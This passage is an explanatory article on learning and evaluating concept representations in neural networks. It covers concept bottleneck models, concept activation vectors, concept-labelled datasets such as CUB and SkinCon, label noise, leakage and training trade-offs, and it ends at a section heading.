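# Learning concept representations with and without concept annotations, and evaluating concept-based explanations

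## What a concept representation is and how one can be learned

A concept-based explanation explains a neural network's output in terms that people use for the subject. A network that identifies bird species from photos computes thousands of numbers between input and output, none of which has a labelled meaning. People often explain such a network with a heat map of the pixels that most affected the output. A bright patch on the head shows where the evidence was, but not whether the network used the beak's shape, its colour, or the eye next to it. Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), in their survey of the field, *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give this limitation as the main reason for using concepts, and add that explanations in pixels may mean little to non-experts.

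*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) describes a radiologist who grades knee arthritis with a network's help and wants to know whether the grade would change if the X-ray showed no bone spur. A network that predicts the grade directly from pixels has no component labeled "bone spur" that she could switch off.

### The terms, on one example

Suppose a classifier predicts the species of a bird in a photo, and also whether the photo shows a "curved beak" and a "red wing". Each of these is a concept, a property that a person can name and recognise in an input. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) defines a concept more precisely as a symbol paired with the set of things it applies to, so "red wing" is the phrase together with every photo that shows one. A concept annotation, or concept label, records whether a given photo belongs to that set. People normally provide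 these annotations.

A number inside a network may be high for certain photos and low for the rest. The photos with high values form a set, even if no one has a word for it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat concept learning as aligning the human-defined set with this model-induced one. A concept representation is the number, or list of numbers (a vector), that someone interprets as standing for a concept. That interpretation can be wrong, which is why much of the field is about evaluation.

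The backbone is the part of the network that turns raw pixels into features, the numbers that later layers work on. It is often pretrained on a large image collection. A probe is a small classifier trained on those features to predict one property. If a probe can pick out red-winged birds from the features of a network trained only to identify species, the features contain information about red wings, though the network may not use it.

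A common metric for a probe is its AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose a probe for red wings gives two photos with red wings scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two photos without them 0.5 and 0.1. It ranks three of the four positive-negative pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Researchers also use "concept" more broadly than this, and Poeta and colleagues distinguish four kinds. A symbolic concept is one that people define in advance, such as "curved beak". An unsupervised concept basis is a cluster of similar samples that a network has formed, such as green birds. A prototype is a training image or a piece of one, such as a particular hooked beak that serves as the standard for others. A textual concept is a phrase such as "a bird with bright feathers", often written by a language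 model and stored as a vector. Clusters and prototypes come without names, so someone has to look at them and decide what they show.

### From image to concepts to label

*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026), a suite of tests for concept-based models, describes the general form of these models in three steps, using notation from the survey *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026). The backbone g turns an input x into features, z = g(x). A concept predictor h turns the features into concept scores, c = h(z). A label predictor f turns the scores into a predicted label, ŷ = f(c). The functions g and h are usually complex, but f is usually simple, often one layer of weighted sums, so that a person can follow the last step by hand.

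A made-up case with three species shows what that looks like. Let b be the score for "curved beak" and w the score for "red wing", both between 0 and 1, and let f pick the species with the highest total:

- hyacinth macaw: 2b − 2w
- scarlet macaw: 2b + 2w − 2
- red-winged blackbird: 2w − 2b

A photo with b = 0.95 and w = 0.10 gives totals of 1.7, 0.1 and −1.7, so the classifier returns "hyacinth macaw", and the explanation is that the model scored the beak as curved and the wing as not red. If a birder notices that the wing is red but in shadow and sets w to 1, the totals become −0.1, 1.9 and 0.1, and the output changes to "scarlet macaw". Replacing a predicted concept value and observing the output is called an intervention. Koh and colleagues stress that an intervention changes a value inside the model and nothing about the bird. It shows how the model gets from concepts to species, which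 may differ from how concepts and species are related in the world.

In this example each concept is a single number. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives a more general version that covers most current designs. Each concept gets a vector, and a separate scoring function converts the vector into a probability that the concept is present. A person reads the probability, but the label predictor receives the vector, which can hold much more information. Hard concepts remove this difference by giving the predictor only yes or no, while soft concepts give it a probability, an unbounded score or a vector.

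The chain also rests on the assumption that once the concepts are known, the image provides no further information about the label. Two concepts are not enough to satisfy this for 200 species, since any two species with curved beaks and red wings become indistinguishable. Completeness is the degree to which a set of concepts suffices to recover the label. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that incomplete sets are normal in practice, because annotation is expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept that a future task will need.

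### Built in, or extracted afterwards

In a concept bottleneck model (CBM), f receives only the concept scores. Everything the model uses to choose a species passes through c, which is why editing a concept can change the prediction. Koh and colleagues contrast this with a network that predicts concepts and species side by side from the same features. Such a network may predict "red wing" accurately, but editing that prediction does not change the predicted species, because the network does not use it to choose the species. They also consider models in which f receives both the concepts and direct input from the image. Editing a concept in these models has some effect, but the direct input may still carry the evidence that the user meant to remove.

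The alternative is to extract an explanation from a finished model without changing it. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known method. A user collects a set of images that show the concept and a set of random images. Some experiments in the paper used as few as 30 concept images from a search engine. A linear probe learns to separate the two sets by their activations, the numbers that one layer of the network produces. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to the probe's boundary, pointing towards the concept's side. The method then reports the fraction of a class's images for which moving the activations slightly in that direction would raise the class's score. If a zebra classifier relies on stripes, the fraction for "striped" should be high.

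Even a random collection of images yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the training, typically 500 times with new random images each time, and discarded concepts whose results did not differ reliably from 0.5.

Extraction does not reduce the model's accuracy and suits models that cannot be retrained. Its weakness, according to Poeta and colleagues, is that the network was never required to learn the concepts. Koh and colleagues found that linear probes on a standard bird classifier made roughly three times as many concept errors as their bottleneck models. A bottleneck ensures that the output depends on the concept scores, but it does not establish what those scores mean.

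### How much the training data reveals about the concepts

Methods differ most in what they receive about concepts during training. The table runs from the most to the least.

| Source of supervision | What it amounts to for the bird classifier | One method |
|---|---|---|
| A human label for every concept | Each photo carries a yes or no for "curved beak" and "red wing" | Concept bottleneck model |
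| A few labels, or paired examples | A small labelled subset, or pairs of photos that differ in only a few properties | Adaptive-ML-VAE |
| Labels from another model | A model trained on images and text scores each photo against the phrase "red wing" | Label-free concept bottleneck model |
| Task labels only | Species names | Self-explaining neural network |
| No labels | Photos, or the features a backbone computes from them | Sparse autoencoder |

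*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes a trade-off between control and scale. Full annotation fixes what each concept is supposed to mean, but it takes an enormous amount of human labour. Learning without annotation scales freely, but the user has to work out afterwards which concepts the method found. The survey also calls learning without annotation "low-trust", which is a judgement about control rather than a measurement. Even when a human label fixes the name of a score, someone still has to check that the score represents the named concept.

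The methods in the middle of the table cause most of the confusion in the literature. Sinha and Zhang classify learning from concepts annotated by a language model as supervised, since the training still uses concept labels. Alshami and colleagues classify methods that draw their concepts from pretrained models as unsupervised, since no person labelled anything. Both usages are defensible, but a claim about "unsupervised concepts" is hard to assess without knowing who or what supplied the labels. The table's ranking is also rough, because another model can label every photo for every concept, which is more than a few hundred human labels provide, but the labels include its mistakes.

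*Is Disentanglement All You Need?* (Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues, 2021) points out that people who supply paired examples as hints rarely know the true factors behind an image, only what they perceive. The paper therefore treats the factors that result from these hints as concepts in the ordinary sense.

With human labels, each concept is named before training, and the model learns a number to match the name. The typical failure is that a number called "red wing" tracks something else, perhaps the foliage in which red-winged birds tend to sit. Without labels, the model learns a representation first and someone names it later. The representation may then capture a real pattern but be given the wrong name, or no short name may fit. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) show in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* that the two approaches share a mathematical structure.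 Bottleneck models and sparse autoencoders both learn a set of directions in feature space and describe each image by non-negative amounts of them. They differ in how they select the directions. Many different sets can reconstruct the same features equally well, so reconstruction alone cannot identify the directions a person would recognise.

Whether a method needs concept labels is independent of whether it builds the concepts into the model. Concept activation vectors require labelled examples of each concept and are used to explain a model that has already been trained, whereas a self-explaining network learns concepts as part of the model, without concept labels.

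### A short history

Classifiers that work through named properties are older than the current wave of neural networks. In *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) wanted to recognise animals for which they had no training images, so they learned attributes such as shape and colour from other animals and then identified a new one from its description. Their dataset held over 30,000 images of 50 kinds of animal, described by 85 attributes. Networks that went straight from pixels to labels soon became more accurate than such systems. According to Koh and colleagues, the belief that working through concepts must reduce performance dates from this period.

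A second line of work came from the study of representations. Gupta and Narayanan (2024), in *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement*, trace its start to the observation that images with a common property, such as red cars, lie close together in a network's internal space. Work on disentanglement tried to go further and learn, without labels, a representation in which each part varies with only one underlying factor of the data. In 2019 Locatello and colleagues showed that the data alone cannot identify such a representation, because infinitely many solutions fit the data and there is no reason to expect most of them to match human categories.

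Concept activation vectors, presented at a conference in 2018, shifted attention to existing models. Self-explaining networks appeared in the same year. In 2020 Koh and colleagues returned to the older bottleneck design with modern networks, and their best bottleneck misidentified 19.9 per cent of test birds, against 17.5 per cent for a standard network. Using concepts now seemed to reduce accuracy only slightly, but it required annotations. From 2023 label-free bottlenecks reduced the need for human annotation by using language and vision-language models to propose and score the concepts. Over the same years sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's features as a few active units from a large learned dictionary, became a standard tool for language models and then spread to vision. Researchers have since combined these approaches. In 2024 Rao and colleagues built a bottleneck from units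 that a sparse autoencoder had discovered, and named the units afterwards. Three of the five models without human concept labels that Alshami and colleagues tested in 2026 use sparse autoencoders.

### Three questions for evaluation

Concept accuracy and AUC compare scores with labels as a first check of whether a representation matches its concept. They don't measure what else a score may contain, so researchers use mutual information for that. The mutual information between two quantities is the amount, in bits, by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. In a collection that is half scarlet macaws and half hyacinth macaws, knowing whether a bird's wing is red identifies its species, which gives one bit of information. In a collection of scarlet macaws and red-winged blackbirds, where every wing counts as red, it gives no information about the species.

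Now suppose that in the second collection the "red wing" score is always 0.9 for the macaws and 0.8 for the blackbirds. Each answer is correct, but the score also distinguishes the two species. This extra information, one bit that the true label does not contain, is called leakage.

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches the model. A good match between a representation and its concept does not guarantee it. For example, the network that predicts concepts and species side by side can label every red wing correctly while its choice of species depends on something else. The output can also depend on a score exactly as the explanation states, even though the score is labeled with the wrong concept.

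*Interpreto* (2025), a software library for explaining language models, sets a demanding standard for whether people can use a concept representation. A user should be able to simulate the model by predicting the concept scores from the input and then the output from the scores. A list of 112 bird attributes, the number Koh and colleagues used, might be accurate and faithful but still too long for a birder to keep in mind.

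The usual measurements address some of these questions better than others. Espinosa Zarlenga lists three: the accuracy of the final prediction, the accuracy of the concepts, and whether the final prediction improves as correct concept values replace predicted ones. Concept accuracy is evidence of whether the representation matches the concept, and the replacement test is evidence of whether the model uses its concepts properly. A computer can calculate all three from a labelled test set, so none of them measures whether reading the explanation helps a person predict what the model will do.

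## Choosing and checking a dataset with concept labels

Researchers who train a concept bottleneck, or test whether a network has learned a concept, need data with concept labels, but such data are scarce. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) reviewed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models and found that 72 used the same collection of bird photos. Much of the field's evidence therefore depends on how a few groups labelled a few datasets, mostly for other purposes.

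### The main datasets

The last column of the table says whether a dataset marks where in the image a concept appears.

| Dataset | Size | Concepts | Source of the labels | Labels apply to | Regions marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 737,280 images | 5 | The program that drew the images | Each image | No |
| 3D Shapes | 480,000 images | 6 | The program that drew the images | Each image | No |
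| CUB-200-2011 | 11,788 photos of 200 bird species | 312, usually cut to 112 | One crowdworker per photo | Each image originally, each species in the usual version | 15 body-part points |
| CelebA | 202,599 photos of faces | 40 | A commercial labelling company | Each image | 5 facial points |
| Animals with Attributes 2 | 37,322 photos of 50 kinds of animal | 85 | People who rated each kind of animal | Each class | No |
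| Broden | About 63,000 images | 1,197 | Annotators of the datasets it combines | Each image | Outlines for most concepts |
| Pascal-Part | 10,103 photos | Parts of 20 object types (the count varies by version) | Human annotators | Each image | Outlines |
| PartImageNet | About 24,000 photos of 158 classes | 40 types of part | Human annotators | Each image | Outlines |
| Knee X-rays | 36,369 X-rays | 18, usually cut to 10 | Radiologists | Each image | No |
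| Derm7pt | 2,022 photos of 1,011 skin lesions | 7 | Dermatologists | Each lesion | No |
| SkinCon | 3,886 photos of skin disease | 48 | One dermatologist, with checks by others | Each image | No |
| CEBaB | 15,089 restaurant reviews | 4 | Five crowdworkers per review | Each text | No |
| Robot captions | Descriptions of up to 7,680 robots | 9 | The program that generated the robots | Each text | No |

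Programs drew the images in dSprites and 3D Shapes, so the labels contain no errors. Each dSprites image shows a white shape on a black background, and the images vary in the shape's form, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. Each 3D Shapes image shows one object in a room, and the images vary in the object's form, size and colour, the colours of the floor and wall, and the viewing angle. Both datasets contain every combination of these values exactly once, so no factor predicts another. This makes them suitable for testing disentanglement, because any overlap between two learned concepts must come from the method. They can't be used to test how well a method works when people disagree about the labels.

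CUB-200-2011 (CUB) suits work on fine detail because many of its species differ only in the colour or shape of one part. CelebA is much larger, but some of its attributes, such as "attractive", are matters of opinion. Skirzyński and colleagues also point out that correcting a face attribute often has no clear practical purpose. CelebA is therefore more useful for studying subjective and correlated concepts than for testing whether corrections are useful in practice.

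Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2) gives all photos of the same kind of animal the same labels, so every zebra photo has the label "stripes". It suits the same task as its predecessor, the animal dataset of Lampert and colleagues, but it is poorly suited to separating concepts from one another. Its labels form a grid of 50 animals by 85 attributes, and a grid with 50 rows has at most 50 linearly independent columns. At least 35 of the attributes are therefore exact weighted sums of the others, however many photos the dataset contains.

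Broden combines four earlier datasets and covers objects, parts, colours, scenes and textures. Researchers mainly use it to name units in a trained network, by finding the concept whose outlines best match the areas where a unit responds. Pascal-Part and PartImageNet outline parts such as a dog's head or a car's wheel. They are useful for testing whether the evidence for a part, but not for other kinds of concept, lies in the right place in the image.

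Medical datasets tend to have fewer images but better-qualified labellers. The knee X-rays that Koh and colleagues used for the first CBMs come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of over 4,000 patients. Their concepts are clinical signs such as narrowing of the joint. Severity is graded on an ordered scale, so the data also suit models that predict a number instead of a class. Derm7pt records seven signs that doctors use to recognise melanoma, so its concepts are closely tied to the diagnosis.

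*SkinCon* (Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) labels skin photos with concepts meant to apply across many diseases. Two dermatologists chose 48 standard terms, such as "plaque" and "ulcer", before they reviewed the images, and one dermatologist then labelled every image. The photos cover light, medium and dark skin, so researchers can measure errors for each group. In the paper's test, a bottleneck with 22 of the concepts separated malignant from benign lesions with an AUC of 0.73 on medium skin tones and only 0.54 on the darkest.

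Daneshjou and colleagues also checked the labels in two ways. A second dermatologist reviewed the concepts already marked on 323 images and agreed with 97.6% of them, which can catch wrong labels but not missing ones. Two others labelled 956 images from scratch and agreed with the original labels 94% of the time. The 94% may be weak evidence that the labels are reliable, because the images in the first check had on average only about 3.3 of the 48 concepts marked. If the 94% counts every concept on every image, someone who marked nothing would have agreed about 93% of the time.

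Fewer text datasets have concept labels. *CEBaB* was the only one with explicit concept labels in the literature up to July 2023 that Poeta and colleagues surveyed. Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022) built it from 2,299 restaurant reviews, which they asked crowdworkers to rewrite as if one aspect of the visit had been different, for example with terrible lobster instead of excellent lobster. Workers then rated the food, service, ambiance and noise in each text as positive, negative or not mentioned, and gave the restaurant one to five stars. Because each rewrite keeps the rest of the review the same, a researcher can measure how much the food alone changes a classifier's output. Researchers can't do this with ordinary reviews, because good food and good service often occur together.

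Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) write in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* that concept-labelled datasets for language models are not yet systematically established. The robot captions that Skirzyński and colleagues released fill a small part of this gap. A language model wrote one to three sentences about each robot from a list of its body parts. Some versions describe a part only vaguely or leave it out, which lets researchers test what happens when the text never states a concept. The captions are short and artificial, so results on them are weak evidence of performance on ordinary documents.

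### Hidden choices in CUB

CUB's creators collected labels for 312 concepts, though many papers describe it as a dataset of 112. Each photo went to one paid worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who marked each attribute as present or absent and rated their certainty from 1 (not visible) to 4 (definite). Koh and colleagues then took a majority vote within each species, so an attribute marked present in most photos of a species counted as present in all of them. They kept only the attributes present in at least 10 species, which left 112.

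The vote was meant to remove careless labels, but it also removes real differences between birds. Male red-winged blackbirds have a red shoulder patch, while females are streaky brown. If most of the photos show males, every female gets the label "red wing" and loses the labels for her own plumage.

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared species-level labels with labels for individual photos on the same 112 concepts. The two matched in about 82% of cases. Counting only the labels that workers were certain about discarded 45% of the data and raised the match rate to about 84%, so low-confidence guesses explain little of the mismatch.

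According to the audit, workers' labels disagree with the species labels for three reasons: a part may be out of view, birds of one species may differ, and workers make mistakes, such as describing the tail in a photo that shows only the head. In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the concept was present in the worker's label and absent in the species label. Hidden parts produce the opposite pattern, so most of the disagreement probably comes from variation within species and from errors.

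### Recognising the species instead of the concept

Every photo of a species has the same 112 labels, so a network can identify the species first and then output that species' labels. If it always identifies the species correctly, its concept accuracy is 100%, even on photos that don't show the tail. Restricting the network to hard (yes-or-no) concepts does not remove this shortcut, because the full set of answers can still identify the species.

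A network that reported only what each photo shows would score lower on this measure, matching about 82% of the species labels if the workers' answers were all correct. In Park and colleagues' experiments, a standard bottleneck trained on species labels reached 96.5%. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that to score well above 82%, a network must predict features that are typical of the species but not visible in the photo. The exact threshold is uncertain because the workers' mistakes also lower the 82% figure, but a score of 96.5% is still weak evidence that the network looks at each beak and wing.

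Saralajew and colleagues also trained three types of classifier to identify species from the workers' per-image labels alone, without the photos. The best one, a small neural network, identified 37.5% of the test birds, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. Bottleneck models commonly exceed 70% on the same task.

A network that uses only the listed concepts could still exceed 37.5%, because some of the labels are wrong and because the photo shows details that a yes-or-no label does not record, such as how curved a beak is. But the gap is too large to attribute the extra accuracy to those concepts without further tests. In the audit's tests of trained models, much of the extra accuracy came from evidence in other parts of the image.

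### What wrong labels do to a model

Park and colleagues measured the effect of label errors by flipping each concept label in CUB and AwA2 with a probability of up to 40% and training standard bottleneck models on the altered data.

| Share of concept labels flipped | None | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB: concept accuracy | 96.5% | 91.6% | 85.4% |
| CUB: species accuracy | 74.3% | 50.4% | 4.0% |
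| CUB: species accuracy after correcting every concept | 99.8% | 95.7% | 53.1% |
| AwA2: animal accuracy | 86.5% | 82.3% | 41.9% |

Even 10% label noise lowered species accuracy on CUB by 16.6 points. Flipping only the concept labels did almost as much damage as corrupting both the concept and species labels, so noise in the concept labels was the main problem. At 40% noise, the model was less accurate even after a user corrected every concept than a cleanly trained model was without corrections, because its last step had learned the wrong link between concepts and species.

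Average concept accuracy hides most of this because the accuracy loss was uneven. Roughly 23% of the concepts lost more accuracy than average. At 40% noise, the model predicted these correctly only 39.6% of the time, compared with 98.6% for the rest. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts most important for recognising it were all in that 23%.

Rarity is one likely reason. Suppose 100 of 1,000 photos show a concept, and 40% of the labels are flipped. Then 60 of those 100 photos keep the label and 360 of the other 900 gain it, so only one in seven photos with the label shows the concept. Flipping labels does much less damage to a concept that appears in half of all photos, since 60% of the photos with the label still show it.

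Targeted corrections helped at moderate noise levels. At 20% noise, correcting five randomly chosen concepts per photo raised species accuracy from 50.3% to 56.2%, while correcting the five with the least certain predictions raised it to 71.2%.

Random flips simplify real mistakes, which tend to affect particular colours or body parts. The experiment also doesn't predict the effect of the 18% mismatch in CUB, because a majority vote makes the same error for every photo of a species. A network can learn such a consistent error without losing accuracy, so it can predict species well but misdescribe individual birds.

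### The labelled dataset changes the explanation

Methods that use labelled concepts to explain a trained model, such as concept activation vectors, take the concepts from a second collection of images, called the probe dataset. *Navigating the landscape of concept-supported XAI* (Shams Khoozani, Sabri and colleagues, 2024) lists the concept dataset among six factors that determine how well such methods work.

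In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how much the choice of dataset matters by explaining the same model, which recognises 365 kinds of scene, with two datasets. They used ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images), two subsets of Broden that label objects and their parts.

The first method approximates the model's predictions with a weighted sum of concepts. The main concepts for "hockey arena" included grandstand, goal and ice rink when the data came from ADE20k, but were plaything and road when it came from Pascal. The explanation for "corn field" included the concept "dog" only with Pascal, where dogs appear in 12% of images, compared with 0.5% in ADE20k.

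A second method names individual units in the network by the concept they respond to most. Of 123 units, 60 received very different names from the two datasets. One was named "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal. A unit can respond to several things, so both names might have been partly right, but the score for the other dataset's name was usually too low to count as a match.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also computed concept activation vectors for 32 concepts with each dataset. The two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. This is weaker evidence than the changed lists and names, because quite different directions can separate the same images in a space with hundreds of dimensions. In each case, researchers should choose a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data and treat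 the explanation as valid only for images like those in it.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also question whether the model could have used the concepts at all. If bathtubs are harder to recognise than bathrooms, a network is unlikely to detect a bathtub first and infer a bathroom from it, as people tend to assume. They compared how well concepts and classes can be recognised using average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks the images that show something above those that don't. They adjusted it so that rare and common items are comparable. The median was 7.6% for Broden concepts and 37.5% for scenes. For CUB, it was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. All five of the main concepts in one explanation of "bathroom", from toilet to screen door, were harder to recognise than the bathroom.

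The comparison somewhat favours the classes, because their scores came from a network trained to recognise them, while the concept scores came from simple classifiers on the features of a network trained for another purpose. But the researchers repeated the scene test with features from a network trained on scenes and found no significant difference. They recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class they explain, and fewer than about 32 per explanation, because people struggle with more.

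### Benchmarks with known rules

When a method does poorly on real data, the cause may be the method or the labels. Skirzyński and colleagues built two data generators with known concepts and a known rule for deriving the answer from them.

The first generator draws cartoon robots of two invented types. A formula uses a robot's body parts to calculate the probability that it belongs to one type. Researchers can change the formula, make a part rare, lower the resolution until the knees disappear, or remove some of the labels. They can also present the same robots as images, text or tables. The second generator draws Sudoku boards with handwritten digits. Its 27 concepts state whether each row, column and block contains every digit once, and a board is valid only if all 27 are true. Researchers can vary the handwriting, the resolution, the size of the board and the share of wrong answers in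 the training data.

The robots dataset tests whether a person correcting a model's concepts can help it beat an ordinary network, which was right 88% of the time. A standard bottleneck with concepts from the true formula was right 84.5% of the time before corrections and 92.0% once every concept was correct. The researchers then replaced the single concept "pointy feet" with the six specific foot shapes in the training images, as an annotator who had seen only those images might. With this list, the bottleneck reached only 85.7% even after perfect corrections. Four foot shapes, found on 40% of the test robots in total, were missing from the list. The corrected model was right on 77% of those robots and 92% of the rest. Three newer designs that let extra image information reach the final step also failed to beat the ordinary network with this list.

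Labels from another model caused a different failure. When CLIP, a vision-language model, labelled the training images, replacing every predicted concept with its true value lowered the standard bottleneck's accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. To find out why, the researchers rounded each model's own concept scores to yes or no. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, even though rounding didn't change which concepts the model predicted to be present. The models had relied on the exact values of the scores, which is a form of leakage, and correcting the scores erased that information.

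The average accuracy of the person or model making corrections was also a poor guide to how much the corrections helped. A simulated expert and a language model each answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly, but the expert's corrections achieved 42% of the improvement from perfect corrections, and the language model's only 11%. Most of the language model's errors were about knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

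The Sudoku boards test automation, in which the model must be 99% accurate on the boards it decides by itself and passes the rest to a person. On sharp images, the standard bottleneck decided 80% of the boards and the ordinary network decided 3%. On blurred images, the bottleneck's share fell to 59%, although each concept detector was only a few points less accurate. Small errors add up over 27 concepts. If each concept is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, 24% of boards contain at least one error. If each is wrong 3% of the time, 56% of boards do.

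The ordinary network was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it had only 600 boards to learn from and its layers were generic, while the bottleneck's layers already grouped the cells into rows, columns and blocks. Part of the gap therefore comes from knowledge the researchers built into the bottleneck. Skirzyński and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to real tasks with the same structure, such as checking that a form meets every requirement, but warn that the absolute savings may be too optimistic.

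### Checks before training

A researcher can find many of these problems from the labels alone, before training a network on any images.

To check agreement, a second person should label a random sample without seeing the first person's answers. Their agreement should be corrected for chance, for example with Cohen's kappa, κ = (p − e) / (1 − e), where p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected if the two people labelled independently. If each person marks a concept in 20% of images, they would agree 68% of the time by chance (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8), so an observed agreement of 82% gives a kappa of only 0.44. For class-level labels, it is useful to compare the class-level label with a fresh label for each sampled image.

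A dataset should record whether a concept is visible separately from whether it is present, because a part that is out of view may not be absent. In CUB, the concepts that workers most often could not see, such as details of the tail, also had the lowest agreement between species labels and photo labels. Training can skip the labels for hidden parts, but it should not drop every uncertain label. When Saralajew and colleagues kept only the labels that workers were certain about, those labels were less useful for identifying species than the full set.

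The balance check counts the positive examples for each concept, overall and within each group of interest. In the larger part of SkinCon, 26 of the 48 concepts appear in fewer than 50 images, and Daneshjou and colleagues left them out of their experiments. Plain accuracy is misleading for rare concepts, because a model that always predicts "absent" is 98% accurate on a concept that appears in 2% of images.

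The simplest test for correlation is to count, for each pair of concepts, how many images show both, only the first, only the second, or neither. If almost every bird has either both a curved beak and red wings or neither, a network cannot learn from the labels to tell the two concepts apart. When labels are assigned per class, the count should be of classes instead of images, because a thousand photos of one species all have the same combination.

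The last check is to predict the task from the true concept labels with a simple classifier and compare its accuracy with an ordinary network's. This test is meaningful only with per-image labels, because class-level labels can simply encode the class. A low score means the concept list is incomplete, the labels are noisy, or both. In the robot example, the concept list is incomplete because it leaves out elbows. The bottleneck reached only 92% even with every listed concept correct, while a model given every body part could reach 99%. With real data, a researcher can carefully relabel a sample and repeat the test. If the score barely changes, missing concepts are the more likely cause.

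## Training with human concept annotations

The most direct way to use concept labels is to train a network to predict them. To build a concept bottleneck model, Koh and colleagues take an ordinary image classifier, resize one layer so that it has one unit per concept, and add a loss that trains each unit to predict its concept's label. The model needs the labels only during training.

### The losses and the three training orders

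A loss measures how wrong a prediction is, and training adjusts the network to reduce the loss. For a yes-or-no concept, the usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. If a photo shows a red wing and the model gives "red wing" a probability of 0.9, the concept loss is −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11. At a probability of 0.1, it would be 2.30. The task loss is calculated the same way from the species prediction.

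Koh and colleagues compare three ways to train the part that produces the concept scores ĉ and the label predictor f:

- Independent training fits the scores to the concept labels and, separately, fits f to the true concept labels. Only after training does f receive predicted scores.
- Sequential training fits the scores to the concept labels first, then holds that part fixed and fits f to the predicted scores.
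- Joint training fits everything at once, by minimising a weighted sum of the two losses:

L = L_task(f(ĉ), y) + λ Σⱼ L_concept(ĉⱼ, cⱼ)

Here y is the true species, cⱼ is the true label for concept j, and λ sets the weight given to the concepts. As λ approaches 0, joint training becomes ordinary training without concepts. As λ grows, joint training approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues chose λ = 0.01 for birds and λ = 1 for knee X-rays. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) uses the same values and warns that its results depend heavily on them.

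The training order affects how much extra information gets into the scores and reaches the species prediction. In the earlier example, the "red wing" score is always 0.9 for scarlet macaws and 0.8 for red-winged blackbirds. Under independent training, f learns from concept labels that equal 1 for both species, so it cannot learn what the difference between 0.9 and 0.8 means. Under sequential training, species labels never influence the scores, but a difference can still arise as a side effect of learning the concept, and f can learn to use it.

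Joint training can also create the gap. Lowering a blackbird's score from 0.9 to 0.8 raises its concept loss by 0.12, which adds only 0.0012 to the total loss at λ = 0.01. If the model would otherwise have to guess between the two species, using the score to tell them apart could lower the task loss by up to 0.69. This reduction can outweigh the added concept loss even at λ = 1, so a larger λ discourages the model from encoding extra information in the score but doesn't prevent it.

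Joint training therefore suits a model that will mostly run without human corrections. Independent training suits a model whose users will supply many of the concept values, because f has learned from true values. Sequential training is a compromise in which species labels don't influence the concept scores, but f can still adapt to the concept predictor's typical mistakes. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (2022) describes a similar trade-off, in which joint training gives higher accuracy and sequential training gives more robust concepts.

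### The 2020 results

The table gives Koh and colleagues' original results. The knee column shows root mean square error on a severity scale from 0 to 3, and lower is better in every column.

| Training | Knee grade error | Wrong species | Wrong bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network, no concept labels | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% (linear probe) |
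| Concepts and species side by side | 0.425 | 16.2% | Not given |

On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce task performance. On the birds, joint training also had the lowest concept error, but the concept labels were assigned per species, so a model can lower that error by recognising the species.

The knee models also needed less data. A sequential bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the X-rays matched an ordinary network trained on all of them. Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation from a simplified case in which all relationships are linear. With k concepts, d input dimensions, and noise variances σ_C² in the concepts and σ_Y² in the target, the bottleneck's excess error, as a share of the ordinary model's, is at most

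(k/d · σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

as the training set grows. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input dimensions and concepts a tenth as noisy as the target, the bound is 0.10. If the concepts are as noisy as the target, it rises to about 0.5. Few, clean concepts help most, which fits clinical signs better than crowdworkers' descriptions of birds.

In another test, Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background, then changed the pairing for the test photos. The ordinary network misidentified the species in 62.7% of test photos, and the joint bottleneck in 48.2%. Because several species share each concept, a concept appears against many backgrounds in training and is harder to confuse with any one of them.

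These figures are now mainly of historical interest. In the 2026 comparison by Alshami and colleagues, a standard bottleneck identified 70% of the birds and an ordinary network identified 73%. Several newer bottleneck designs matched the ordinary network. Those designs differ mostly in what they pass from the concepts to f.

### Hard concepts

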